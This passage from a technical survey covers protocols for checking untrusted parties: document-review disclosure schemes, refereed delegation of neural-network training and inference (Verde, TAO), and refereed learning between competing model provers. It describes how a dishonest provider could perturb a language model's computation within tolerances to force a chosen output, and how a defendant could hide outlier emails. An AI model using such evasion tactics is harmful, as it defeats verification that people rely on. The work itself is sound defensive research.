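In the example, the long expression comes to about 570, which is below 900, and the other condition holds if *w* is less than 9. This limit on *w* is conservative. If Alice hides enough emails to move the cut-off, she has at least a 99% chance of losing all 900 irrelevant emails, and at most a 1% chance of keeping up to 100 relevant ones from Bob. If she is honest, she loses at most 190 on average, so a lie of this kind benefits her only if *w* is above about 700. An email that would lose her the case might well be worth that much.

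The theorem does not guarantee that Alice will be honest about relevant emails with unusually low scores. Dong and colleagues note that she can hide these outliers with very little risk. She may want to hide them even if *w* = 0. Suppose the two low-scoring relevant emails rank 400th and 800th below the cut-off. If Alice reports both as irrelevant, her labels fit a cut-off perfectly and *c* falls from 27.6 to 9.2. Bob then has a 3.4% chance of seeing either email. Even counting the 900 irrelevant emails she would have to disclose if he did, her average disclosure falls from 123 to about 80. The protocol therefore gives her an incentive to hide relevant emails that don't look like the others, such as messages in code words.

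### Reporting a cut-off instead of labels

The tolerance *k* does not cover a false label that Bob finds, even if it was an honest mistake. So if Alice overlooks one relevant email just below the cut-off, Trent will disclose the whole set.

Dong and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which Alice reports only a cut-off and labels the emails above it. Bob checks those emails, and the court settles disputes without further penalty. Trent samples the emails below the cut-off in descending order, again with a probability that falls with distance. When Bob finds a relevant email and the court confirms it, Trent adds it to the output, raises the probability back to 1 and continues. He discloses everything only if the relevant emails found so far outnumber all the other emails he has passed, which proves that a lower cut-off would have made fewer mistakes.

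The guarantee is weaker. With probability 1 − δ, recall is at least 1 − 3·err(truth)/*N*₊. If Alice reports the best cut-off, the average disclosure is at most 2·err(truth)·ln(*N*)·ln(*N*/δ) + err(truth), where *N* is the total number of emails. In the example, recall is at least 94%, and the limit on disclosure is 320 irrelevant emails.

### The experiment on legal documents

Both versions need a score for every email. Dong and colleagues get the scores from *continuous active learning*, a review method that Cormack and Grossman introduced in 2014. Reviewers label a first batch of documents from a keyword search. A program fits a linear rule to the labels, scores the remaining documents and selects the highest-scoring ones as the next batch. The process repeats for as many rounds as the reviewers want. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a law review article on software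 that helps prosecutors search evidence, reports that widely used review software still works this way and that generative AI supplements the method.

In the combined protocol, Trent runs the learning program. He treats each new batch as a small mailbox ranked by the program's scores, and uses Label-Verification to get the batch's labels from Alice and Bob.

The test used the 723,537 documents mentioned earlier, which come from the TREC 2009 Legal Track, a public research exercise in document review. Matter 201, the request with 2,154 relevant documents, concerned a company's prepay transactions. Matter 202 concerned transactions the company had described as compliant with two accounting standards. Each run had up to 30 rounds of 1,000 documents, with δ = 0.01 and, in the label version, *k* = 1. The researchers ran their protocols ten times and averaged the results. In the baseline, Reveal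 All, Bob sees every document in every batch.

| Protocol | Recall | Irrelevant documents that Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal All | the same as ordinary active learning with true labels | all those in the batches |
| Alice reports labels | the same as Reveal All | up to 50% fewer than Reveal All |
| Alice reports a cut-off | at most 10% lower than Reveal All | up to 75% fewer than Reveal All |

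Some plaintiffs have asked for something close to Reveal All. The law firm Sidley (2024) describes a case against the manufacturer Exactech in which the two sides had nearly identical plans for software-assisted review, but the plaintiffs also wanted to see the unprivileged documents that Exactech's reviewers had coded as non-responsive.

The method reduces disclosure, but Bob still sees thousands of irrelevant documents. After 30 rounds on Matter 201, Reveal All would have shown him at least 27,846, and a 75% reduction leaves about 7,000. The label version's reduction of up to 50% is well short of the 86% in the worked example, probably because a cut-off fits real batches less well. Dong and colleagues conjecture that there is little room for improvement. They compare their method's disclosure on Matter 201, about 20% of the negatives, with the 7% that were critical in their simulated data.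 They call this comparison between different kinds of data suggestive, not rigorous.

The experiment tested only an honest labeller. The simulated Alice reported the true labels in one version and the best cut-off in the other, because the researchers could not work out her best lie without assuming what she wanted. The label version therefore had to match the recall of Reveal All. The results measure how much privacy an honest defendant keeps, while the argument that a dishonest one would be caught relies entirely on the theorems.

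Those theorems cover one batch, and the researchers have none for the whole loop. If each of 30 batches has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 26%. More seriously, the labels from one batch determine which documents the program selects next. Thirty batches contain about 4% of the collection, and nobody checks the rest.

Simulations by Hartline and colleagues suggest how a false label could spread through the loop. They studied evidence favourable to the accused, which US prosecutors must disclose. When this evidence had little in common with the incriminating evidence, and reviewers did not mark the first examples as positive, there was an extreme risk that the program would find no more of it. The data were synthetic and the reviewers were not lying, but a defendant who hid the first few emails on a damaging topic might get the same result. The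 single-batch theorem allows her to hide a few.

### Allowing a fixed number of misfits

Bhandari and Shan instead adapt the critical points. Trent assumes that some rule in the hypothesis class gets at most *L* emails wrong. He tests the reported negatives one by one, as in their basic protocol, but keeps an email on the list if some rule classifies it as relevant and contradicts at most *L* of the other labels. Bob checks the emails left on the list and those that Alice reported as relevant.

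Recall is then at least 1 − *L*/*N*₊, with certainty. If Alice has hidden a relevant email that the best rule also classifies as relevant, Bob is sure to receive at least one hidden email. So she can safely hide only relevant emails that the best rule misclassifies, and there are at most *L* of those.

Disclosure depends on the *robust Leave-One-Out dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of emails such that, for each email in the set, some rule labels it relevant together with at most *L* others in the set. An honest Alice discloses no more irrelevant emails than this number. For linear rules with a margin γ above 1/3, it is at most

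(2 + 2*L*)(γ + 1) / (3γ − 1),

which is *L* + 1 times the limit for data without errors. Here *L* counts emails that lie too close to the boundary as well as those on the wrong side. With a margin of 0.5 and *L* = 2, the limit is 6 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 18 irrelevant emails, compared with 6 when *L* = 0. If there are 100 relevant emails, recall is at least 98%.

For cut-offs on a score, the dimension is only *L* + 1, because a rule that includes the lowest-scoring email in a set includes all the others. In the worked example, Bob would see at most three irrelevant emails, compared with about 123 on average under the 2024 protocol. Both protocols guarantee 98% recall.

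The difference arises because Trent needs a reliable value for *L* beforehand, and he can't take it from Alice's report. Suppose that in a mailbox of 1,000 the top email and those ranked 257th to 512th are relevant, and Alice admits only to the top one. Her report fits a cut-off perfectly. If Trent concluded that *L* = 0, he would have Bob check only one more email, the second, and would miss all 256 hidden ones. The 2024 protocol, which needs no advance limit on errors, would send Bob about six of the hidden emails on average, and the chance of his seeing none is below 0.2%.

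Linear rules also pose a computational problem. Trent needs an oracle that finds the rule with the fewest errors among those that make a given email relevant, and fitting linear rules to noisy data is computationally hard in high dimensions. Dong and colleagues face the same difficulty in an appendix that extends their sampling to many dimensions, where they assume an oracle that finds all the best-fitting linear rules. They also assume that the true best rule stays consistent with Alice's report in a specific geometric sense. They prove a recall guarantee but no limit on disclosure.

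### Paying for each mistake

The robust protocol tolerates mismatches between the rule and the truth, but not mistakes by Alice, because one ruling against her still releases the whole mailbox. Bhandari and Shan add an error-tolerant version. When Bob finds a false label and the court confirms it, Alice corrects that label and Trent runs the protocol again. He stops after the first run in which Bob finds no mistake. Since that last run meets the conditions of the original guarantee, recall is as high as before.

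In each run, Bob sees at most *D* emails that Alice correctly reported as irrelevant, where *D* is the Leave-One-Out dimension or its robust counterpart. Bhandari and Shan put the total at *D* × *E* when Bob finds *E* mistakes, but this omits the final run, so the total should be *D* × (*E* + 1). With a margin of 0.5, *L* = 2 and three mistakes found in separate runs, Bob would see at most 18 × 4 = 72 irrelevant emails. The number may be lower because one run can uncover several mistakes and Trent need not recheck emails that Bob has already confirmed as irrelevant.

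A gradual penalty also limits the damage from a wrong ruling by the court, because Alice's penalty would be at most *D* emails instead of all of them. However, she would then have to adopt the court's false label, and if *L* does not accommodate that label, her corrected report may not fit any of the allowed rules.

The error-tolerant protocol also deters dishonesty less than the basic one. In the basic protocol, a defendant who hides 500 emails loses everything as soon as Bob finds one, but here she can correct that one and wait for the next run. She still gains nothing in the end, because the protocol continues until Bob has the promised share of relevant emails. However, she may force up to 500 extra runs, each with at least one dispute for the court to settle.

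## Refereed delegation: finding the first step on which two computations differ

When the labels come from a computer program, the arbiter has much less to do than the court in document review, which has to judge each disputed email as a whole. If two parties ran the same program on the same input and got different outputs, their computations must first differ at some step, and the arbiter only has to re-run that step. This method, called refereed delegation, lets a client with a weak computer give a long job to powerful machines that it doesn't trust.

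### From two lawyers to two clouds

In *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990, first presented in 1988), Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz compare the client to a judge who hears two lawyers. Both lawyers know the case in detail, but the judge has little time. One lawyer will win if the judge learns the facts, but the judge doesn't know which one.

The protocol can determine which side has a winning strategy in a board game that always ends after a limited number of moves. The verifier asks two provers. If one answers White and the other Black, they play each other, each taking the side it named. The honest prover has named the side that can win and knows the best moves, so it wins. The verifier only has to check that the moves are legal. In a game of 40 moves with 30 choices at each, the verifier follows one line of play out of about 10⁵⁹.

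Computer scientists can rewrite many other problems as games of this kind, including every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*, worked out what a verifier can learn by questioning the two provers privately. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) summarises the results. One round of questions lets the verifier settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds let it settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

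These theorems allow the provers unlimited computing power, which no cloud provider has. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) made the idea practical for ordinary servers. Its prototype, Quin, checks Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round but covers only computations that split well into parallel parts. Kol and Raz independently found a similar protocol and showed how extra rounds reduce communication. If the longest chain of dependent operations has *d* links, *r* rounds require communication roughly proportional to *d*^(1/*r*). For *d* = 10,000, adding a second round cuts communication by a factor of about 100.

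### How the search works

The *state* of a program is everything the computer has stored for it at a given moment. States can be huge, so the parties exchange hashes of them. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash. So a party that has sent the hash of one state can't substitute another state later.

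Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum* (2014), give a clear account of Quin's search:

1. The client gives both parties the same program and input. Each party runs the program and reports the output.
2. If the outputs match, the client accepts them.
3. If they differ, the client asks both parties for a hash of the state halfway through the run.
4. If these hashes match, the client continues in the second half. If they differ, it continues in the first half. It then asks for the state halfway through that half, and so on.
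5. When only one step is left, the parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client checks that step and rejects the party that got it wrong.

Suppose a run has 1,048,576 steps, and the dishonest party makes its first false calculation between states 700,000 and 700,001. The search begins like this:

| Question | State | Hashes | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
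| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | differ | 700,000 to 700,001 |

Each question halves the range, so 20 questions isolate a single step from as many as 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The 40 hashes total 1,280 bytes.

If a dishonest party sends a wrong hash for one state and the right hash for a later one, the search might miss that party's first error. It still ends at a step that one of the parties got wrong, because the range always begins with a state on which they agree and ends with one on which they disagree.

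To check the step, the client needs only the data that the step uses. Quin keeps the program's memory in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each piece of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. A party can prove that a piece belongs to the tree by sending the piece with one neighbouring hash from each level. For a tree of a million pieces, the party sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

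Van den Hooff and colleagues give an example of a small program that computes F(5) = 28 in eight steps. One intermediate result, G(5), is twice another, H(10). Suppose two servers agree on the first four steps, which end with H(10) = 11, but then one reports G(5) = 22 and the other 24. The client doubles 11 and rejects the second server, without computing F(5) or H(10) itself.

### Why one honest party is enough

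Every state that an honest party reports is correct, including the last one on which both parties agree. The dishonest party therefore started the disputed step from a correct state and reported a wrong result, so the honest party can't lose the dispute. If there are several parties, the client picks two with different outputs, eliminates the loser and repeats until only one output is left. With *k* different outputs, this takes at most *k* − 1 disputes, and an honest party's output always survives.

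A majority vote requires more than half of the parties to be honest. Suppose a client hires three servers, each of which has a 20% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If the dishonest ones all give the same false answer, a majority vote accepts it with probability 10.4%. Refereed delegation fails only if all three are dishonest, which has probability 0.8%. With only two servers, it fails with probability 4%, whereas a vote between two servers can end in a tie.

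If all the parties are dishonest, the client gets a false output and can't tell it from an honest one. The parties' independence therefore matters more than their number. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who rent machines in the same data centre could suffer the same faults.

### Verde: from the training step to the operator

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, designed Verde for the training and use of neural networks. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues report that a protocol from the 2013 paper is already in commercial use, with payments that encourage competing provers to be truthful.

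The basic search is too slow for training because the states are large. A checkpoint of Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), takes around 15 seconds to hash on the computer that Arun and colleagues used. Hashing a checkpoint after every step of a million-step training run would take about 174 days.

In the first phase, Verde finds the disputed training step with far fewer checkpoints. Suppose each trainer saves 100 checkpoints during a run of a million steps, one every 10,000 steps. If the final results differ, both trainers send the hashes of all 100, and the referee finds the first mismatch. The trainers then re-run the 10,000 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The referee again finds the first mismatch, and the trainers re-run the 100 steps before that, saving a checkpoint after each one. A final comparison identifies the step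 where they diverged. Each trainer has repeated 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run.

In general, with *N* checkpoints per level, the trainers repeat at most this share of the job:

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1).

With 20 checkpoints per level, the trainers repeat 5.3% of the job, and the saved parameters of Llama-8B take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, they take up a few terabytes. Simple halving corresponds to *N* = 2, and the trainers would then have to repeat almost the whole job.

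A single training step is still too much work for a weak referee. In each step, the model makes predictions, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters. These computations consist of operators, such as matrix multiplications, connected in a graph. In the second phase, the trainers repeat the disputed step and write a record of each operator's type, its connections, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the referee a hash of each record, in order, and the referee finds the first record on which the trainers differ.

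A checkpoint hash in the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree built from all the operator records of the latest training step. The referee rebuilds this root from the hashes in the second phase and checks that it matches the checkpoint hash. Without this check, a dishonest trainer could make up a new account of the step once it knew where the dispute was.

Both trainers then reveal the disputed record in full. What the referee does next depends on where the two versions differ:

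| Difference | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operator or its connections | Compares both versions with the client's description of the model |
| An input from the starting checkpoint | Asks both trainers for a Merkle proof that the checkpoint contains their input; only the honest trainer can give one |
| An input from an earlier operator | Looks up that operator's output, on which both trainers have already agreed |
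| An output | Obtains the inputs from the trainers and runs the operator itself |

Only the last case requires the referee to run part of the model. Even the largest operator in most language models, a matrix multiplication, splits into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. According to Arun and colleagues, settling a dispute over one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

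### Making honest computers agree exactly

The procedure assumes that two honest trainers always get identical results. Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) don't guarantee this, because they round after every operation and the order of additions affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because rounding removes the 1. A GPU divides a long sum among many processing units, and different GPU models divide it differently. Even a tiny difference in the result produces a different hash. Two honest trainers could therefore end up in a dispute, and the referee would reject whichever one's result didn't match its own.

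Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library of operators that always carry out the arithmetic in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps calculates different entries in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. The loss of parallel work makes programs slower, as these measurements against the standard software show:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
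|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead of about 60% for Llama-1B on an A100 is thus a favourable case. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs, often at lower precision.

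An earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. Arun and colleagues cite a slowdown of 20% to 40%. However, the method records 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 18 terabytes over a million steps, and it fails if a hardware difference is too large for rounding to remove.

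### What it costs compared with a proof

Refereed delegation at least doubles the computing time because two trainers do the same job. With RepOps on A100s, training Llama-1B twice takes about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) the computing time of one ordinary run. On T4s, it takes about 9.5 times as long. A dispute adds roughly 5% if the trainers keep 20 checkpoints per level.

A cryptographic proof would let the client use a single provider, with no need for an honest second party. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, they cite proofs that took over a minute for one prediction and about 15 minutes for one training step. At that rate, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports rapid progress on proofs of single predictions,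 which now take from tens of seconds for small image networks to tens of minutes for large language models. A client can check these proofs in seconds.

### Allowing small numerical differences

Developers who find RepOps too slow or too restrictive can instead use identical hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the GPU architecture, drivers and software for each request, so that anyone with the same setup can reproduce the output exactly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that developers can also use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places instead of the usual arithmetic. But this changes the model's calculations.

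TAO uses ordinary hardware and arithmetic, and accepts outputs that differ slightly. One provider runs the model and commits to the result. Anyone can re-run the model and challenge the result within a set period. As in Verde, the parties then narrow the dispute to one operator, but they ignore differences below a tolerance that depends on the operator. To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, measured how far the results differed, and tripled the largest differences.

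The method takes little computation. The settings it requires slowed the language model Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. In tests on four models, isolating the disputed operator took 11 to 13 halvings, and the challenger did work equivalent to 0.39 to 1.24 ordinary runs of the model. If nobody checks the result, there is no second run, but a false result goes undetected. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that systems of this type often wait several days for challenges before a result becomes final.

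TAO doesn't require exact agreement, so it loses part of the one-honest-party guarantee. Once the dispute is narrowed to one operator, the parties can check its output against a mathematical limit on rounding error without relying on anyone's honesty. But for language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences that Yao and colleagues measured. They simulated a dishonest provider that spread tiny changes through the network to make the model choose a particular next word. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded while staying within the limit.

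No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances. But settling a dispute with those tolerances requires a committee that re-runs the operator and votes, so close cases again depend on an honest majority. The attack tests also don't rule out a better attack. If a model's scores for "relevant" and "irrelevant" are nearly tied, rounding in an honest run can decide the label, and a dishonest provider could choose whichever label it preferred.

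Statistical tests give a weaker guarantee, because they don't prove that any single output is right. They are still useful against providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares its predictions with the words the provider returned. The test can detect that a provider has stored the parameters in a lower-precision 4-bit format. After 300 tokens (words or parts of words), it rates an altered run as more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of random pairings. However, the verifier needs enough computing power to run the model itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also measures how far a run departs from an ideal one at full precision.

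### Correct output, possibly false labels

Refereed delegation can guarantee that a label is what a specified program produces from a specified input, but not that the label is true. In the critical points protocol, Trent could rent computers to apply Bob's classifier to the whole mailbox and make sure that he received its real output. But if the classifier misses a relevant email because it is written in code words, every honest computer will report the same wrong label, and there will be no dispute.

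The same applies to training. Verde makes sure that the trainers used the data the client specified. If someone had put false labels in that data, an honest trainer would have to train on them, and the referee would reject a trainer who corrected them.

The client must also be able to specify the program. Canetti and colleagues point out that existing protocols for refereed delegation cover only deterministic, fully specified computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. Verde's referee needs the model's structure, starting parameters and training data. A company that keeps its model secret would at least have to commit to hashes of it and reveal parts to a referee. Alice's lawyers can't supply anything similar, because a human judgement about an email has no recorded sequence of states for the court to search.

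## Refereed learning: choosing between two models with one look at the truth

Refereed delegation needs a program that every party can run. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues use competing provers to decide which of two models is closer to the truth, a question that no known program answers. The learner, who acts as the verifier, can send inputs to both models and see their outputs, but it knows nothing about their code or training. It gets help from two provers, one of which is honest, but it doesn't know which.

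In the earlier protein example, where each look at the truth requires an experiment, the models might predict whether a pair of proteins will bind. The provers could be the companies that sell the two models, each with its own laboratory.

### What the learner is promised

The *loss* of a model is its average penalty over the inputs that occur in practice. With *zero-one loss*, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the loss is simply the error rate. A refereed learning protocol guarantees that

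loss of the chosen model ≤ α × (loss of the better model) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the dishonest prover does. Here α is the multiplicative error (1 or more), η is the additive error, and β is the probability of failure. The table shows the highest error rate that the chosen model could have under three guarantees.

| Guarantee | If the better model errs on 5% of inputs | If it errs on 0.01% |
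|---|---|---|
| α = 1, η = 0.01 | 6% | 1.01% |
| α = 1.1, η = 0.01 | 6.5% | 1.011% |
| α = 1.1, η = 0 | 5.5% | 0.011% |

An additive error of 0.01 is tolerable for mediocre models but not for very accurate ones. In the last column, it would let the learner choose a model that makes about 100 times as many mistakes as its rival.

### One check for any number of disputes

The simplest protocol has no multiplicative error (α = 1):

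1. The learner draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true label of every input.
3. If the reports differ anywhere, the learner picks one disputed input and finds its true label itself.
4. The learner adopts the whole report of the prover who was right about that input. If there was no dispute, it adopts the common report.
5. It counts each model's errors against the adopted labels and chooses the model with fewer.

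One check is enough because the honest prover's report is true throughout. Any label the provers agree on must be correct. When they disagree on an input, only the honest prover can be right, so checking that input's label identifies the honest prover, whose answers settle every other dispute. The method also works when the learner asks its questions one at a time. The learner uses the provers' shared answer until they first disagree, checks the disputed label, and from then on uses only the answers of the prover who was right.

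Refereed learning requires the same party to be right about every item, whereas the two-report protocol at the start allowed either party to be right in each dispute but would have sent all 1,080 disputes to the arbiter.

If both provers are dishonest, the protocol can fail even when they lie about different inputs, because the learner adopts the whole report of whichever prover was right on the input it checked. Suppose one company falsifies a single label and the other falsifies 40 different ones. If the learner picks a disputed input at random, it has a 1 in 41 chance of adopting the report with 40 false labels, and otherwise adopts the report with one.

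Honest mistakes cause the same problem. If an honest laboratory gets two labels wrong and its dishonest rival falsifies ten others, the learner has a one in six chance of believing the rival. The proof also requires the true label to be the same each time someone looks it up. A borderline pair of proteins that binds in one experiment and not in the next could discredit the honest prover.

### Checking only where the models disagree

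An input on which both models give the same answer can't show which is better. If the learner accepts a small multiplicative error, α = 1 + ε, it can therefore ask the provers for labels only where the models disagree. Up to constant factors, it then needs (1 + 1/ε²)/η random inputs, and the provers need to find the true labels for 1 + 1/ε² of them.

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the learner draws about 10,100 inputs and runs both models on them. If the models' error rates differ by more than 0.01, the models must disagree on more than 1% of inputs, so the learner can expect at least 101 disagreements. The provers run experiments on 101 of these inputs, and the learner runs at most one experiment.

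| Method | Inputs drawn | Labels from each prover | Labels the learner finds itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prover, α = 1 | 10,000 | none | 10,000 |
| One prover, α = 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two provers, α = 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| No prover, α = 1.1 | 10,100 | none | 101 |
| Two provers, α = 1.1 | 10,100 | 101 | 1 |

The row for one prover comes from earlier work on PAC verification. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves a lower bound of the same order for a closely related task. A verifier who checks a model's claimed error rate with the help of one untrusted prover must itself evaluate on the order of 1/η inputs.

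The constant factors matter in practice. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one model is wrong wherever the two disagree. If the worse model makes at least 1.1 times as many errors as the better one, it is wrong on at least 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, of the disagreements. (Leaving out the errors that both models make can only increase the ratio.) At exactly 52.4%, a sample of 101 disagreements identifies the better model only about 68% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 1,200 labels, but the learner still needs to check only one of them.

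The paper is also inconsistent about the number of inputs to draw. The theorem's formula has 1/η, but the written protocol has 1/η², which would mean drawing over a million inputs in this example. A standard Chernoff bound shows that 1/η is enough.

### When disagreements are too rare to find

If no additive error is allowed, the learner must choose well even between two models that hardly ever disagree. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) equally likely inputs, and the models disagree on 10,000 of them. A random input then has a 1 in 110 million chance of being useful.

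The provers may know where the two models disagree. The learner can confirm any disagreement they send by running both models on that input, but a company that wants to sell its model would send only inputs on which that model is right. So the learner also needs to know that its sample of disagreements is random, which Canetti and colleagues achieve with two protocols, certifiable sum and certifiable sample.

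*Certifiable sum* lets the learner find a total over all inputs, such as the number of disagreements, without adding it up itself:

1. One prover states the total and how much of it comes from each half of the inputs. The learner rejects the claim if the two parts don't add up.
2. The other prover points to a half for which the figure is false, or to either half if both figures are true.
3. The first prover splits that half in two and states both parts, and the provers continue in this way until one input is left.
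4. The learner checks the claim about that input.
5. The provers swap roles and repeat the procedure. The learner accepts a total that has passed.

In an example with eight inputs, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, the models disagree on 010, 101 and 110. A dishonest prover claims there are four disagreements.

| Round | First part: claimed (true) | Second part: claimed (true) | The honest prover points to |
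|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 to 011: 1 (1) | 100 to 111: 3 (2) | the second part |
| 2 | 100 to 101: 1 (1) | 110 to 111: 2 (1) | the second part |
| 3 | 110: 1 (1) | 111: 1 (0) | the second part |

The learner runs both models on input 111, sees that they agree, and rejects the claim. A prover who starts with a false total will be caught, because a false total always has at least one false part. An honest prover is safe because all its figures are true, whichever part its opponent picks. For a trillion inputs, the procedure takes 40 rounds per prover. It halves the range each round, like the search for a disputed step in a computation, but it searches through sums instead of states.

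*Certifiable sample* then prevents the provers from choosing which disagreements the learner sees. In the simplest version, all inputs are equally likely:

1. The learner finds the number of disagreements, *n*, with certifiable sum.
2. It draws a random number *i* from 1 to *n*.
3. The provers name the *i*-th disagreement in numerical order.
4. The learner runs both models on that input to confirm that they disagree. It then uses certifiable sum to confirm that exactly *i* − 1 disagreements come before it.

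In the small example, if the learner draws *i* = 2, the only acceptable answer is 101. A prover who answers 110 instead fails the last test, because two disagreements come before 110.

If some inputs are more likely than others, the learner picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the provers name the input whose range of cumulative probability contains that number. The learner checks the answer using sums of probabilities. The parties must round these probabilities to a fixed number of binary digits, which slightly distorts the sample, but each extra digit halves the bound on the distortion.

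The learner compares the models as before, using a random sample of disagreements. For zero-one loss, Canetti and colleagues prove that the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. The learner again needs about 1 + 1/ε² true labels, however rare the disagreements are. If the provers can also look up the truth, they can answer all the learner's queries, including those to the models. The learner then makes only one query of its own, to settle the first dispute.

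### When some errors are worse than others

Many models predict quantities, where a large error is worse than a small one. Suppose two models recommend drug doses and differ on 1,000 patients. Model A is off by 1 milligram on 999 of them and right on the last. Model B is right on the 999 and off by 10,000 milligrams on the last. Model B's total error is about ten times as large as A's, but a random sample of 100 of these patients leaves out the last one 90% of the time, and B then looks perfect.

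Canetti and colleagues therefore make the chance of sampling an input proportional to its probability times the distance between the two predictions. The disastrous case now makes up 91% of the sample on average. For each sampled input, the learner calculates each model's share of the two models' combined error, then chooses the model with the lower average share. To calculate the sampling probabilities, the learner needs the average distance between the models, which it gets from certifiable sum.

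This method works for any loss that is a metric (a distance that obeys the triangle inequality), but the guarantee is weaker, with a factor of 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε. The 3 comes from using the triangle inequality twice. Suppose the better model has loss *L* and the other model has loss more than (3 + ε)*L*. The first use shows that the average distance between the two models' predictions is more than (2 + ε)*L*. The second shows that the better model's average share of the error is at most *L* divided by this distance, and so below 1/(2 + ε). This is less than half, so a large enough sample will identify the better model. The two inequalities are both exact only on inputs where the better model makes no error, so the protocol probably performs better than the factor of 3 suggests.

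### What the learner must be able to look up

The protocols without additive error assume that the learner can find the true label and the probability of any input it chooses. Canetti and colleagues prove that it needs both abilities. If either is missing, the limit mentioned earlier, on the order of 1/η random samples, applies, so the learner cannot achieve an additive error of zero.

Suppose a hospital learns the correct diagnosis only for patients who happen to come in. Two diagnostic models differ on one rare disease, which affects a share η = 0.001 of patients, and one of the models is always right. The dishonest prover behaves as an honest one would if the other model were always right. Both provers give consistent accounts, and the hospital can't tell which is true until a patient with the disease arrives. After 100 patients, there is only about a 10% chance that one has arrived. A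 laboratory that can test any pair of proteins doesn't have this difficulty.

The argument about probabilities is similar. Suppose the learner knows the truth about every input. Each model gets exactly one input wrong, and the two inputs differ. Only one of them ever occurs, with probability η. Each prover says that the input its favoured model gets wrong is the one that never occurs. If the learner can't look up the probabilities, it must wait until one of the two inputs turns up.

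This requirement rules out many natural uses. For example, nobody can state the probability that a user will ask a chatbot a particular question. Couteau and colleagues study audits in which a public program generates the test data from random seeds, which suggests a workaround. If the learner treats the seed as the input, every input has the same known probability. The guarantee then covers the generated questions, which may differ from those that real users ask.

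### How much work the provers must do

If an additive error is allowed, the provers only have to label a sample, but otherwise they may have to search all possible inputs for disagreements. Suppose each model outputs yes on a single secret input, and one of the models matches the truth. A prover that can only run the models must try a large share of the 2^*d* inputs (about 10³⁰ for *d* = 100) before it finds either secret input.

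Reading the models' code doesn't remove the problem in general. Canetti and colleagues prove this with 3-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a given formula made of three-variable conditions. From the formula they build two models that each take an assignment as input. Both output yes only if the assignment satisfies the formula, but one also requires the first variable to be true, and the other requires it to be false. They then pick one model at random to serve as the truth.

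If some assignment satisfies the formula, the models differ and one of them has zero loss. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the protocol must choose that model with probability at least 2/3. If no assignment satisfies the formula, both models always output no, and the protocol matches the random pick half the time. Repeating the experiment a fixed number of times distinguishes the two cases. A refereed learning protocol that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which computer scientists generally believe is impossible.

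The provers can work faster if they know something about the models. For example, each model might depend on only 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features. The provers then need to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, to find every disagreement. The learner doesn't have to know the relevant features in advance, because a prover can show that a feature matters by giving two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different answers from the model. However, a learner with no provers would need only on the order of 2¹⁰ queries, about 1,000, so the provers do much more work than they save.

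### If both provers have something to gain

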